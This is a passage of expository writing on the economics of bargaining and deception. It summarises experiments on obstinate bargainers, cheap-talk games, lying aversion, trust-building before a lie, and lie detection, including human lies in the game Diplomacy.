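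Say that Anna demands a share *a* and Ben a share *b*, and that the two add up to more than 1. If Anna concedes, she gets 1 − *b*. If Ben concedes first, she gets *a*, which is *a* + *b* − 1 more. Delay costs her a fraction *r* of what she could have had by conceding, so waiting one more day costs her *r*(1 − *b*). If λ is the chance per day that Ben concedes, waiting gains her λ(*a* + *b* − 1) on average. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

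λ = *r*(1 − *b*) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

If Ben conceded faster than this, Anna would never give in, and if he conceded more slowly, she would give in immediately.

Suppose two bargainers each demand 60 percent, delay costs 10 percent a day, and each has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate. Then each concedes at a rate of λ = 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 percent a day. The longer a bargainer holds out, the more likely she is to be obstinate.

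| Day | Chance that a given bargainer is still holding out | Chance that she is obstinate if she is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 5 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 14% | 37% |
| 15 | 5% | 100% |

By day 15, every flexible bargainer has given in. Since a flexible bargainer is always indifferent between waiting and conceding, the contest is worth only 40 percent of the original sum to her, the same as conceding on the first day. Two flexible bargainers who recognised each other could have had 50 percent each. The contest costs them a fifth of the money, even though the chance that two bargainers are both really obstinate is only 1 in 400.

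A slightly stronger reputation helps a lot in this model. If Ben's chance of being obstinate is 10 percent and Anna's is still 5, he needs 11.5 days to convince her that he is obstinate, and she needs 15 to convince him that she is. Equilibrium requires both to become certain at the same time, so Anna must concede at the very start with a probability of 50 percent. A flexible Ben then gets 60 percent half of the time and the equivalent of 40 percent otherwise, for an average of 50, while Anna still gets 40.

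There is some evidence that obstinate bargainers exist. Heggedal and colleagues point out that some proposers in ultimatum games keep demanding more than 80 percent of the money even in late rounds, when they have had time to learn that such demands are unprofitable. The costly counteroffers that Ochs and Roth found also fit this, because an obstinate bargainer turns down any offer below her demand, even if she can't do better later. Abreu and the economist Rajiv Sethi showed in 2003 that evolution need not eliminate obstinate bargainers if flexible ones are at even a tiny disadvantage from using a more complicated strategy.

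### Copying a stubborn computer

In a real negotiation, nobody knows how many obstinate people there are or what they demand. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) created obstinate players by programming computers to make a fixed demand and never concede. Two players each stated a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, each repeatedly chose whether to insist or give in. Some opponents were the programmed computers.

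People copied the computers, making high demands substantially more often when computers were among the possible opponents than when everyone was human. But they made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts, and they took longer to agree. They therefore conceded more slowly than the formula requires, and by the reasoning above, the best response to such an opponent is to give in at once. A few people opened by asking for only a third, perhaps to avoid a conflict, and a stubborn opponent would do well against them.

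### When the other side can walk away

In 2002, the economists Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed that feigned stubbornness can stop working when bargainers have alternatives. If Anna can get more elsewhere than an obstinate opponent offers, she leaves. Ben, who is bargaining with her, therefore gains nothing by pretending to be obstinate, because she would leave him too.

Heggedal and colleagues tested this with 392 students in Oslo and Copenhagen. Pairs took turns proposing how to split a sum that shrank by 10 percent after each round. Selfish, flexible players should have agreed at once, with about 53 percent going to the player who made the first offer. In some sessions, a quarter of opponents were robots that always demanded 70 percent, and everybody knew this. In some sessions, either player could also end the bargaining, which gave each of them a third of the current sum, slightly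 more than the 30 percent a robot would leave.

The table shows how people behaved after three practice games. The delays are for pairs of humans.

| | Humans who opened by demanding 70% | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, nobody can leave | 45% | 1.6 rounds |
| Robots, either player can leave | 13% | 0.3 rounds |

Without robots, about a tenth of people demanded more than two thirds, whether or not players could leave. Heggedal and colleagues consider these people naturally obstinate, because they kept making such demands even though responders who could leave almost always did. By that measure, about a third of people in the first row of the table were imitating the robots.

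Because people imitated the robots, a demand for 70 percent was weaker evidence that a player was a robot. When nobody could leave, only about 43 percent of such demands came from robots, compared with about 72 percent when players could leave. A responder offered 30 out of 100 could accept it or propose an even split of the 90 that remained after a refusal, which would give her 45. If the other side refused and she then accepted 30 percent of the remaining 81, she would get about 24. Making the counteroffer was therefore better than accepting 30 if it had more than a 28 percent chance of success. For the chance to be that high, about half of the humans who had demanded 70 percent would have to back down.

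The right to leave did not save money overall, because people used it too often. Many responders walked away from offers worth more than a third of the sum. Inequality aversion can explain this. If α, the weight a responder puts on getting less than the other player, is one half, an offer of 40 percent is worth only 40 − ½ × 20 = 30 to her. That is less than the third that each player gets if she leaves. A bargainer who knows only that the other side can get 33 percent elsewhere will therefore sometimes offer too little.

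### How knowingly people use reputation

The change from 45 to 13 percent shows that people weren't just copying a number the experimenters had suggested, since both conditions had the same robots and a button for demanding 70 percent. People could have dropped the demand for a simpler reason than reputation, because it takes only one step of reasoning to see that a responder who can get 33 won't accept 30. But that doesn't explain why so few people demanded 70 percent when there were no robots and nobody could leave. The robots must have made the demand look more promising, most likely because others might mistake a human who made it for a robot.

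Heggedal and colleagues also tested whether the robots merely let greedy people pass off their demands as a robot's. In an extra condition, players learned after each game whether their opponent had been human. About the same number of people demanded 70 percent, so embarrassment had not been holding many people back.

Without robots, people did not noticeably imitate the obstinate humans among them, although in the model they have a reason to. They may not have thought of it, or they may not have known what an obstinate person would demand. To make this easier to guess, Heggedal and colleagues allowed only demands of 50 or 70 percent in another condition without robots. Demands of 70 percent became 15 percentage points more common, but the increase was significant in only one of two statistical tests. Nobody asked the players what they believed about their opponents, so the experiment can't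 settle which explanation is right. Many people will imitate stubborn players when an experimenter has announced that such players exist and what they demand, but there is little sign that people try to build a reputation for stubbornness on their own.

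## Lying in one-shot sender and receiver games

A bargainer who misleads the other side by acting like a stubborn robot risks losing the deal. Misleading people with words is less risky. Economists call messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody "cheap talk". In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can convey when one person has information and another has to act on it. For example, a stock analyst may know how a company is really doing but want investors to think it is doing better. How much he can credibly tell them depends on how far apart their interests are.

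### Why a rational receiver stops listening

A simple version of the model uses five numbers. A computer picks a number from 1 to 5 at random and shows it only to the sender. He sends the receiver a message from 1 to 5, and she then chooses an action from 1 to 5. She wants her action to match the number. He wants it to be two steps higher, and she knows this. If *S* is the number and *A* is her action, she earns

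110 − 20 × |*S* − *A*|^1.4

points, and he earns

110 − 20 × |*S* + 2 − *A*|^1.4

Each player gets 110 points if the action is exactly what they want, 90 if it is one step off, 57 if two steps off and 17 if three. At four steps off, they lose 29 points.

If she believed every message, he would send 3 when he saw 1, 4 when he saw 2, and 5 the rest of the time. She can foresee this, so she shouldn't take his messages literally. But perhaps he could still tell her something vaguer, such as whether the number is low or high. The table shows the four ways to divide the numbers and what she would do if she trusted him.

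| Low numbers | High numbers | Her action after "low" | Her action after "high" | Sender who gains by lying | Action he wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 5 | 1 | 3 or 4 | One who sees 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 to 5 | 1 or 2 | 4 | One who sees 2 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 | 4 or 5 | One who sees 3 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 5 | One who sees 4 | 6 |

Every division into "low" and "high" fails, because a sender who sees the highest of the low numbers would rather say "high". In the second row, a sender who sees 2 wants her to choose 4. If he tells the truth, she chooses 2 at most, which pays him 57. If he lies, she chooses 4, which pays him 110. Dividing the numbers into more groups fails for the same reason. In equilibrium, she learns nothing from his message and chooses 3 whatever he sends. Theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

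Both players would do better if he told the truth and she believed him. She would know the number and earn 110 points, instead of about 81 on average, and he would earn 57 every time, instead of about 49 on average. He can't bring this about by promising to be honest, because once she believed him, he would earn more by exaggerating.

The sender and receiver can communicate a little if their interests are closer. If the sender wants the receiver's action to be only one step above the number, he can credibly tell her whether the number is 1. Suppose she chooses 1 when he says it is 1, and 4 otherwise. When he sees a 1, he gets 90 points for telling the truth and 57 for lying.

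### How much people give away

*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) tested the theory on students in Los Angeles. The secret number was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver could choose any action from 1 to 9. The sender wanted an action that was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 higher than was best for the receiver. No two students played each other more than once.

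The table shows how closely messages followed the numbers and actions followed the messages. A correlation of 1 means they moved together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

| How much too high the sender wants the action | Number and message: equilibrium | Number and message: actual | Message and action: equilibrium | Message and action: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
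| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Messages became less informative as the players' interests moved apart, which was Crawford and Sobel's main prediction. But except in the top row, players showed what economists call overcommunication, with senders revealing more and receivers trusting them more than they would in equilibrium.

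Receivers lost points by trusting senders. When the sender wanted an action four steps too high, receivers earned 65.8 points on average, but they could have earned about 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium. Students showed no clear sign of learning over a session of 31 rounds.

Receivers could profit from the messages only if they knew roughly how much senders exaggerate. When the message was 5, the secret number averaged 3.25, and in 44 percent of cases it was 1. Cai and Wang's students seem not to have corrected enough for this exaggeration.

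### Steps of exaggeration

The level-k model can explain overcommunication if level 0 is defined differently than in guessing games. If level-0 senders chose messages at random, they would already be babbling. Economists therefore assume that a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes the sender. The table shows what this assumption implies in the five-number game when the sender wants an action two steps too high.

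| Level | Sender's message when the number is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Receiver's action after message 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Equilibrium | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 |

A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe him, so he names the action he wants. A level-1 receiver expects this, so if she gets a 5, she works out that the true number is 3, 4 or 5 and chooses 4. With each further step of reasoning, senders exaggerate more, until they all send 5 and the message carries no information. If people stop after a step or two, the messages still reveal something about the number.

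Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, had students at the California Institute of Technology play this game for 45 rounds. The sender wanted the receiver to choose an action zero, one or two steps higher than was best for the receiver. They classified 18 percent of senders as level 0, 25 percent as level 1, 25 percent as level 2 and 18 percent as equilibrium players. The remaining 14 percent best responded to what receivers actually did.

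### What liars look at

Wang and colleagues also recorded where some of the senders looked and how wide their pupils were. A sender had to look at a table of payoffs, with one row for each possible number, to work out what he wanted. Senders looked at the row for the true number about five times as long as at any other row. This is a poor way to plan a lie, because the receiver doesn't know the number and a sender who wants to predict her reaction should think about the other rows too.

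Wang and colleagues classified some senders as level 1 or level 2 from their messages, and these senders mostly looked at the payoffs that a player of that level needs. Their pupils also widened when they lied, by about 2 percent for every step between the message and the truth, measured just after they chose the message. Pupils widen with both stress and mental effort, so this could be a sign of guilt or of hard thinking. Guilt seems the less likely explanation of how much information senders revealed, because those who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies, while people who care about the receiver would be expected to tell smaller ones.

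The receivers could not see any of this. They chose the wrong action 58 percent of the time when the sender wanted one step too much and 78 percent of the time when he wanted two. Wang and colleagues then predicted the number from the message and the rows the sender had looked at longest. They fitted their formula to two thirds of the rounds and tested it on the rest, where its predictions were wrong at most 40 percent of the time.

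| | Sender wants one step too high | Sender wants two steps too high |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers' actual earnings | 87.5 | 80.9 |
| Earnings if they had followed the prediction | 101.7 | 98.0 |
| Most they could earn | 110 | 110 |

The predictions would have raised receivers' earnings by 16 to 21 percent, or about 60 percent of the possible improvement. In the right-hand column, receivers earned the same as they would have by always choosing 3, so trying to interpret the messages gained them nothing on average.

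These figures come from only ten senders, who did not know that anyone might use their gaze against them. If they had known, they could have looked at a false row on purpose. The design also forced them to study the payoff table. In an easier version that displayed the sender's bias on the screen and kept the same pairs together, the predictions would have achieved only 44 and 24 percent of the possible improvement.

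### A simpler game in Taiwan

If limited reasoning causes overcommunication, people should overcommunicate less when the game is easier to think through. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had 118 people at National Taiwan University play 20 rounds with five numbers and then about 40 with three. With three numbers, a one-step bias is enough to make babbling the equilibrium.

When senders had no reason to exaggerate, almost all of them told the truth in both games. When they had a reason to, people overcommunicated in both games but came closer to equilibrium in the simpler one. The share of level-1 senders was lower in the simpler game, at 25 percent compared with 39 percent, and more senders reached level 2. In both games, 12 to 14 percent of senders were level 0.

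This fits the idea that people reason further when reasoning is easier, but everyone played the simple game second, after 20 rounds of practice. The top level also means something different in the two games. With three numbers, a level-2 sender already plays the equilibrium strategy, so the level-2 group also includes anyone who reasoned further.

Hsieh and Wang also calculated the best responses to how people played in their experiment. In the five-number game with a bias of two steps, a sender should always send 5, because receivers respond to it with an action of about 3.4 on average, rather than the equilibrium 3. A receiver should choose 4 after a message of 5, 3 after a 4, and 2 after anything lower. Players can follow these rules without knowing a particular opponent's level.

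### When people would rather not lie

A sender who reports a 2 as a 2 may be naive or honest. The level-k model classifies both types as level 0, so it alone can't show that limited reasoning causes overcommunication.

In 2005, the economist Uri Gneezy published results from a simpler game he had designed to study people's reluctance to lie. The sender knows what two options, A and B, would pay each player, and the option that is better for him is worse for the receiver. He tells her that one of the options will earn her more, and she chooses between them without seeing the payoffs.

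According to Hsieh and Wang's summary, senders lied more often when they gained more from the lie and when it cost the receiver less. Strategic reasoning can't easily explain this. The receiver never sees the payoffs, so their size can't affect whether she believes the sender, and a selfish sender who expects her to follow his advice should lie even for a small gain.

Gneezy's senders may have cared about the receiver's money rather than about honesty. To separate the two motives, he compared them with people who could get the same selfish outcome without lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) report in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* that people passed up some beneficial choices solely because they involved a lie. At least some people therefore dislike lying in itself.

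### Deceiving people by telling the truth

The share of true messages is an unreliable measure of honesty, because a sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite of what he advises can mislead her by telling the truth. In an experiment published in 2009, the economist Matthias Sutter asked senders in Gneezy's game which option they thought the receiver would choose. About 30 percent told the truth and expected the receiver not to believe it.

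Telling the truth in order to deceive takes one more step of reasoning than an ordinary lie, because the sender has to expect the receiver to expect a lie. It pays only if more than half of receivers do the opposite of what senders tell them, so a sender who deceives this way may well earn less than an ordinary liar.

Sutter relied on what senders told him about their expectations, and people who have just deceived somebody may not be frank about it. Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini (2024), in *Who's the deceiver?*, therefore had senders play a second game in which the sender's message determined the option and the receiver had no choice. Senders could get the selfish option only by lying. The researchers used this second choice to infer what each sender had intended in the first game.

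| Message in the first game | What the sender said he expected | Sutter's method | What the second game suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | She won't follow it | Deceiver | About 40% were honest but thought people distrustful |
| False | She won't follow it | Well-meaning liar | About 70% had meant to deceive and made up an excuse |
| True | She will follow it | Honest | About 25% may have hoped that she wouldn't believe them |

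Overall, about 62.5 percent of senders seem to have meant to deceive, compared with 49.1 percent by Sutter's method. His method wrongly counted some honest pessimists as deceivers, but it missed a larger number of deceivers who lied to the experimenters about their motives.

The 25 percent figure is the least certain. A sender who told the truth in the first game and took the money in the second may have wanted to deceive all along. Or he may have felt that he had been honest once and could now look after himself, or minded lying less when nobody would act on what he said. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt the beliefs people state in games where the truth would embarrass them.

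### Limited reasoning or dislike of lying

Lafky and colleagues set out to compare the two explanations directly with 240 students in Hong Kong. In one of their games, a sender saw whether a color was blue or green, and each was equally likely. He could send "blue", "green" or "either". The receiver then chose X, Y or Z, which paid them as follows:

| Receiver's choice | If the color is blue | If the color is green |
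|---|---|---|
| X | 80 each | 30 for the sender, 10 for the receiver |
| Y | 10 each | 10 for the sender, 80 for the receiver |
| Z | 50 each | 50 each |

In equilibrium, the sender reveals nothing and the receiver always chooses Z. But suppose a selfish sender expects her to take messages literally. If he sees blue, he says "blue" and gets 80. If he sees green, he gets 10 by saying "green" (she chooses Y), 30 by saying "blue" (she chooses X) and 50 by saying "either" (she chooses Z), so he says "either". Both of the messages he sends are true, even though he is willing to lie, and a receiver who takes them literally earns 65 on average instead of 50.

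To find out what senders were thinking, Lafky and colleagues had most of the students play in teams of two. Each student wrote down what she expected the other side to do, what she thought her team should do and why. Teammates read each other's comments and then chose separately, and the computer picked one of their choices at random, so a student who wanted to earn money had good reason to explain her real thinking.

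People overcommunicated in this game. The great majority of true messages were best responses to what the senders expected receivers to do, but few of those expectations matched the equilibrium.

The same students later reported the lower of two dice rolls and earned more for reporting a higher number. Their honesty in this task only weakly predicted their honesty as senders. Students knew whether each round would count towards their opponents' pay, but they communicated the same way in either case. These results held when other students played without teammates, so the team discussions probably didn't cause them.

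Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of overcommunication. Their evidence is strong for this game, but the game gave them little opportunity to observe honesty, because a selfish sender who expects receivers to take messages literally has no reason to lie. In Gneezy's game, the same sender gains by lying, and many people still hesitate to do so. Misreporting a die roll to an experimenter also differs from misleading another student, so someone may object to one and not the other.

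People's dislike of lying is clearer when they can avoid the truth without saying anything false. Lafky and colleagues cite experiments by Santiago Sánchez-Pagés and Marc Vorsatz and by Kiryl Khalmetski and others in which senders used silence or evasion to avoid an outright lie. In pure cheap-talk theory, whether a message is literally false makes no difference, because only the receiver's reaction counts. But when the economist Wood estimated both honesty and levels of reasoning in a game with vague language, limited reasoning explained more of the communication than honesty did.

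More competitive settings don't necessarily make people more suspicious. Robert Forsythe and colleagues let people talk before deciding whether to trade, when one side knew more than the other. Theory predicted that they wouldn't trade, with or without talk. But talking led to more trade, partly because the less informed side was too credulous.

### Committing to a rule for telling the truth

The sender in the five-number game would earn 57 points instead of 49 if he could commit to telling the truth. In other games, a sender can do even better by committing to a mixture of truth and lies.

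Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, used an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The computer draws a ball, and the receiver earns $2 if she guesses its color. The sender earns $2 if she guesses red, whatever its color. Without any information, she guesses blue and he gets nothing.

Before the draw, the sender commits to a rule that the receiver can see. Suppose he always says "red" when the ball is red. The table shows how his earnings depend on what he does when it is blue.

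| Rule for a blue ball | Chance that the ball is red when he says "red" | Her best guess after "red" | His average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "blue" | 100% | Red | $0.67 |
| Say "red" half the time | 50% | Either, so she may as well guess red | $1.33 |
| Always say "red" | 33% | Blue | $0 |

The sender should call half of the blue balls red. If he lies more often, a rational receiver stops believing him. But without a commitment he would say "red" every time, since he has no reason to admit that a ball is blue once he has seen it.

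Fréchette and colleagues had 384 students in New York play 25 rounds. In some sessions, the sender's rule was final. In others, he could change it after seeing the ball, and the computer used his original rule with a probability of 20 or 80 percent. The researchers measured how informative the senders were by the correlation between the ball's color and the guesses that a perfectly rational receiver would have made.

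| Chance that the original rule applied | Equilibrium | Actual, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Between the weakest and strongest levels of commitment, the increase in information was 68 percent of what theory predicts. This doesn't mean that senders earned 68 percent of the money they could have gained.

Senders varied widely around the average. When the original rule had an 80 percent chance of applying, 46 percent of strategies were close to equilibrium. These senders promised to admit to some of the blue balls and broke the promise if they got the chance. In another 30 percent, the sender said "red" almost regardless of the ball's color, both in the rule he announced and after seeing the ball. Fréchette and colleagues call this commitment blindness. Such a sender could make himself believable but acts as if he couldn't,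 and he earns nothing from a rational receiver.

Dislike of lying can't explain commitment blindness, because a sender who hated lying would admit to more blue balls, not fewer. Shallow reasoning about the receiver doesn't easily explain it either, because the receiver can see the sender's rule, so he doesn't have to guess how far she trusts him. These senders seem to have missed the value of commitment, like the people in Poulsen and Roos's experiment who at first chose to look at the other side's demand. Most of those people learned within 15 rounds, but many of these senders still had not.

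The same blindness had the opposite effect when senders could withhold information but not lie. A sender without commitment power should reveal every red ball, so the receiver treats silence as a sign of blue. With full commitment, he should keep quiet about the red balls and about half of the blue ones, so that she guesses red when she hears nothing. Equilibrium informativeness therefore falls from 1.00 under the weakest commitment to 0.50 under the strongest. In the experiment it fell only from 0.90 to 0.77, about a quarter of the predicted change, because many senders kept revealing balls they should have hidden.

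Even a sender who understood all this should have lied less often than in equilibrium, because these receivers did not reliably guess red when "red" was true exactly half the time. Fréchette and colleagues estimate that the most profitable rule would have had an informativeness of about 0.60, which means calling about 37 percent of blue balls red instead of 50 percent. The word "red" would then have been true about 57 percent of the time.

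## Building trust in order to deceive, and detecting lies

In a one-shot game, the receiver can judge a sender only by what he says and what he stands to gain. If they deal with each other repeatedly, the sender can tell the truth for a while, earn the receiver's trust, and save his lie for the moment when it would gain him the most. During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio operators of the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept their transmitters running. The Germans sent Moscow accurate and sometimes important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false report at a decisive moment. The plan did not quite succeed, because the network's leader warned Moscow.

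### Four truths and a lie

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, turned this tactic into a game of 20 periods. In each period, a computer picks 0 or 1 at random and shows it to the sender, who sends the receiver a message of 0 or 1. She chooses any number from 0 to 1 and then learns the truth. If her number is a distance *e* from the truth, she earns

100 × (1 − *e*²)

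points and a human sender earns 100 × *e*², so he wants her to be as wrong as possible. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other.

The receiver's choice shows how much she trusts the sender. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he is lying, her best response is a number 0.1 away from his message.

A fifth of the senders were machines that always told the truth. Receivers knew this and knew that human senders lied half the time on average, but in the main version they did not know what human senders earned. To keep the average at one half, the experimenters made each human sender tell 9, 10 or 11 lies and let the sender choose when to lie. Since every human sender had to lie, dislike of lying can't explain much here.

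A single lie proves that the sender is human. After that, a rational receiver chooses 0.5 whatever the sender says, so the sender's main decision is when to lie first. The patient tactic is to tell the truth four times and lie in the fifth period.

The theoretical benchmark is the sequential equilibrium, which extends the subgame-perfect equilibrium to games in which players lack information and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. In this equilibrium, 14 percent of human senders use the patient tactic. If many more did, receivers would become wary of anyone who had been truthful for four periods, and the tactic would no longer be worth using.

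In the experiment, which used mostly undergraduates in Paris, 28 percent of human senders built trust before lying. They earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied sooner. In equilibrium, the two groups would have earned the same.

### Reasoning from an average

Ettinger and Jehiel's explanation is that most receivers know how often people lie overall but don't ask when they lie. Such a receiver assumes that a human sender is equally likely to lie in every period. After *n* true messages and no lies, she puts the chance that he is a machine at

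0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^*n*)

The table shows what she believes before each of the first five messages if she has seen no lie, and how likely a lie is in equilibrium.

| Period | Her belief that he is a machine | Her belief that he will lie now | Chance of a lie in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 39% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% | 8% |
| 5 | 80% | 10% | 35% |

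The receiver's beliefs are reasonable until the fifth period, when she trusts the sender most and has the most to lose. In the experiment, 28 percent of the human senders, or about 22 percent of all senders, told four truths and then lied. A receiver was therefore more likely to meet one of these senders than a machine.

Among receivers who had seen four true messages, 57 percent trusted the sender more and more through the fifth period. Another 24 percent became more trusting at first but turned cautious in the fifth. The cautious group earned 695 points over the first five periods, while the trusting group earned 615.

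Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that a quarter of senders and a quarter of receivers reason fully, and the rest reason from averages. Senders who reason from averages don't see that telling the truth now will make a later lie more believable, so they lie at random. One in 32 of them will use the patient tactic by chance, which brings the expected share of senders using it to 27 percent. The observed share was 28 percent, but this match is weak evidence because Ettinger and Jehiel chose the figure of a quarter to produce it. Stronger evidence is that the same figure also fits the receivers and implies an earnings gap of 80 points between trusting and cautious receivers, almost exactly the observed gap.

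Receivers weren't generally gullible. In other periods, those who had seen no lie trusted the sender less than they should have, and even after 15 or more true messages they hedged a little.

### Testing the explanation

Ettinger and Jehiel ran several variants of the game. The table shows how many human senders used the patient tactic in each variant, and how many would have done so under each of the two theories.

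| Version | Sequential equilibrium | Three quarters reason from averages | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| Only a tenth of senders are machines | 8% | 27% | 25% |
| Fifth period counts ten times as much | 18% | 27% | 19% |
| Senders choose how often to lie | 14% | 27% | 28% |
| Receivers know what human senders earn | 14% | 27% | 19% |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 14% | 27% | 5% |

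The results from the version with fewer machines clearly favour reasoning from averages. Those from the version with a weightier fifth period are less clear, because 19 percent is almost exactly the equilibrium figure. However, in equilibrium the tactic should have been more common than in the main version, but it was less common. Perhaps the higher stakes drew receivers' attention to the fifth period, since 30 percent of them turned cautious.

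Senders who could choose how often to lie did so 46 percent of the time, showing little sign of the reluctance to lie seen in some one-shot games. Neither theory explains behavior in the shortest version, in which senders seem to have lied almost at random.

The best evidence about receivers' reasoning comes from sessions in which they also estimated the probability that the sender was a machine. Trusting receivers learned no more from a true message in the fifth period than in the fourth. Cautious receivers hardly changed their estimates after a true message in the fourth period, but became much more confident that the sender was a machine after a true message in the fifth. Evidently the cautious receivers expected a human to wait until the fifth period to lie, and the trusting receivers did not.

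Some people learned to expect deception after being deceived. In the last two games of the main version, 30 percent of receivers who had already encountered the patient tactic turned cautious in the fifth period, compared with 3 percent of those who had not. In the version where receivers knew what senders earned, the figures were 60 and 17 percent. In that version, the tactic paid senders well in the first two games but gave them no clear advantage afterwards.

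### How well people spot a lie

Receivers in this game saw only a 0 or a 1. People who can see and hear the other person have more information, but it doesn't seem to help them much. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Typically half of the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, and people were right 54 percent of the time. They recognized 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

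People who saw video without sound were 50.5 percent accurate at telling lies from truths, those who heard only sound were 53 percent accurate, and those who had both were 54 percent accurate. Even a written transcript was more useful than silent video. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people imagine liars as anxious and ashamed, and therefore look for signs of distress. But an honest person who is afraid of not being believed can look just as distressed. In line with this, people seemed more deceptive when they were motivated to be believed. Lies were also somewhat easier to tell from truths when speakers were motivated, so these signs have some value.

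An average score could hide a few gifted lie detectors. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that Bond and DePaulo later looked for them. The best individual score was about 75 percent, no higher than the best score would have been if that many people had all guessed. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

Most people in these experiments could watch a liar but not question him, and sometimes had little reason to care. Economists have since tested detection in settings where lies affect people's earnings. In *What makes communication informative?*, Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal review this work. They report that people who were shown recorded statements from a tax experiment couldn't tell the true ones from the lies (Dwenger and Lohse, 2019). Belot and van de Ven (2017) had buyers and sellers play a game in which one side could deceive the other. People detected deception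 more accurately than theory predicts, but being able to ask questions did not help them.

Von Hippel and colleagues (2015) had groups work on a task with a saboteur among them. About two thirds of participants identified the saboteur, when guessing would have succeeded at most a quarter of the time. Questioning the suspects raised that share only to about 70 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Participants had seen the saboteur at work, so they could judge his actions as well as his words.

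### Two electricians and a homeowner

Anbarci and colleagues' own experiment did find a benefit from conversation. Their game represents a homeowner choosing between two electricians who each claim to be the better one. Two senders each have a quality from 0 to 50. Both senders know both qualities, but the receiver knows neither. She picks one sender and earns his quality in Turkish lira, while he earns 50 and the other sender earns nothing. Selfish senders want to be chosen whatever their quality, so in equilibrium they reveal nothing and she can only guess.

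The 225 participants in Istanbul each played one of three versions. Depending on the version, senders could send a single number as their claimed quality, write one free-form message, or chat with the receiver for three and a half minutes.

| | One number | One written message | Two-way chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers who chose the better sender | 49.6% | 49.6% | 64.0% |
| Senders who stated their own quality exactly | 100% | 61% | 93% |
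| Exact statements that were true, better senders | 34% | 91% | 92% |
| Exact statements that were true, worse senders | 11% | 7% | 15% |

When each sender sent one written message, the better sender usually told the truth and the worse one usually lied. This did not help the receiver, because both typically claimed to be better. In the chats, the receiver could ask for exact figures, and about 10 percent of worse senders admitted to being worse, while none did in a written message.

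Anbarci and colleagues attribute the success of chat to conversations in which the senders gave exact figures and did not contradict each other. Receivers chose correctly in 85 percent of the 26 chats without a contradiction. In the other 99 chats the senders contradicted each other, but receivers chose correctly in 59 percent of them, compared with 47 percent when written messages contradicted each other. More than half of the improvement came from these 99 chats, so receivers may have picked up on something else, such as a slow or evasive answer, though 59 percent in 99 chats could still be luck.

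It is also unclear why questions helped here but not in Belot and van de Ven's game. One possible reason is that the receiver in Istanbul had two rivals who both knew the truth, so the receiver could confront each with what the other had said.

### Lies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players have hours to build trust and abuse it. Each of the seven players runs one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War and tries to capture supply centres, places on the map that let a player keep more armies and fleets. Whoever controls 18 of the 34 centres wins. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate in private and can promise each other anything, but nothing makes them keep their promises. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once, with no dice rolls.

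All units are equally strong, so one army can't drive out another without support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Suppose France attacks a German army in Munich, and Italy has promised to support the attack. If Italy writes that order and nobody helps Germany, the German army must retreat. If Italy orders something else, the attack fails, and France finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed. Players need help to make progress, but only one player can win outright, so they also have reason to betray their allies eventually.

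Peskov and colleagues (2020) had players in twelve games label each message they sent as true or a lie, and flag the messages they received that they suspected were lies. The senders' labels record intent, so a promise made honestly and later broken doesn't count as a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sampled 1,000 messages from these data, and 80 of them were lies. Fewer than 1.7 percent of all the messages were "deceptive moves", the kind of lie the paper set out to detect, so most lies apparently fell into other categories.

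*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) used similar labels in 24 games that included Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy. People sent each other 2,276 messages and labelled 45 of them, about 2 percent, as lies. The recipients caught five of these, or one in nine, whereas people in Bond and DePaulo's experiments caught about half. But those people knew they had to look for lies, and half the statements they heard were lies. A Diplomacy player who believed every message from another person would have been right 98 percent of the time.

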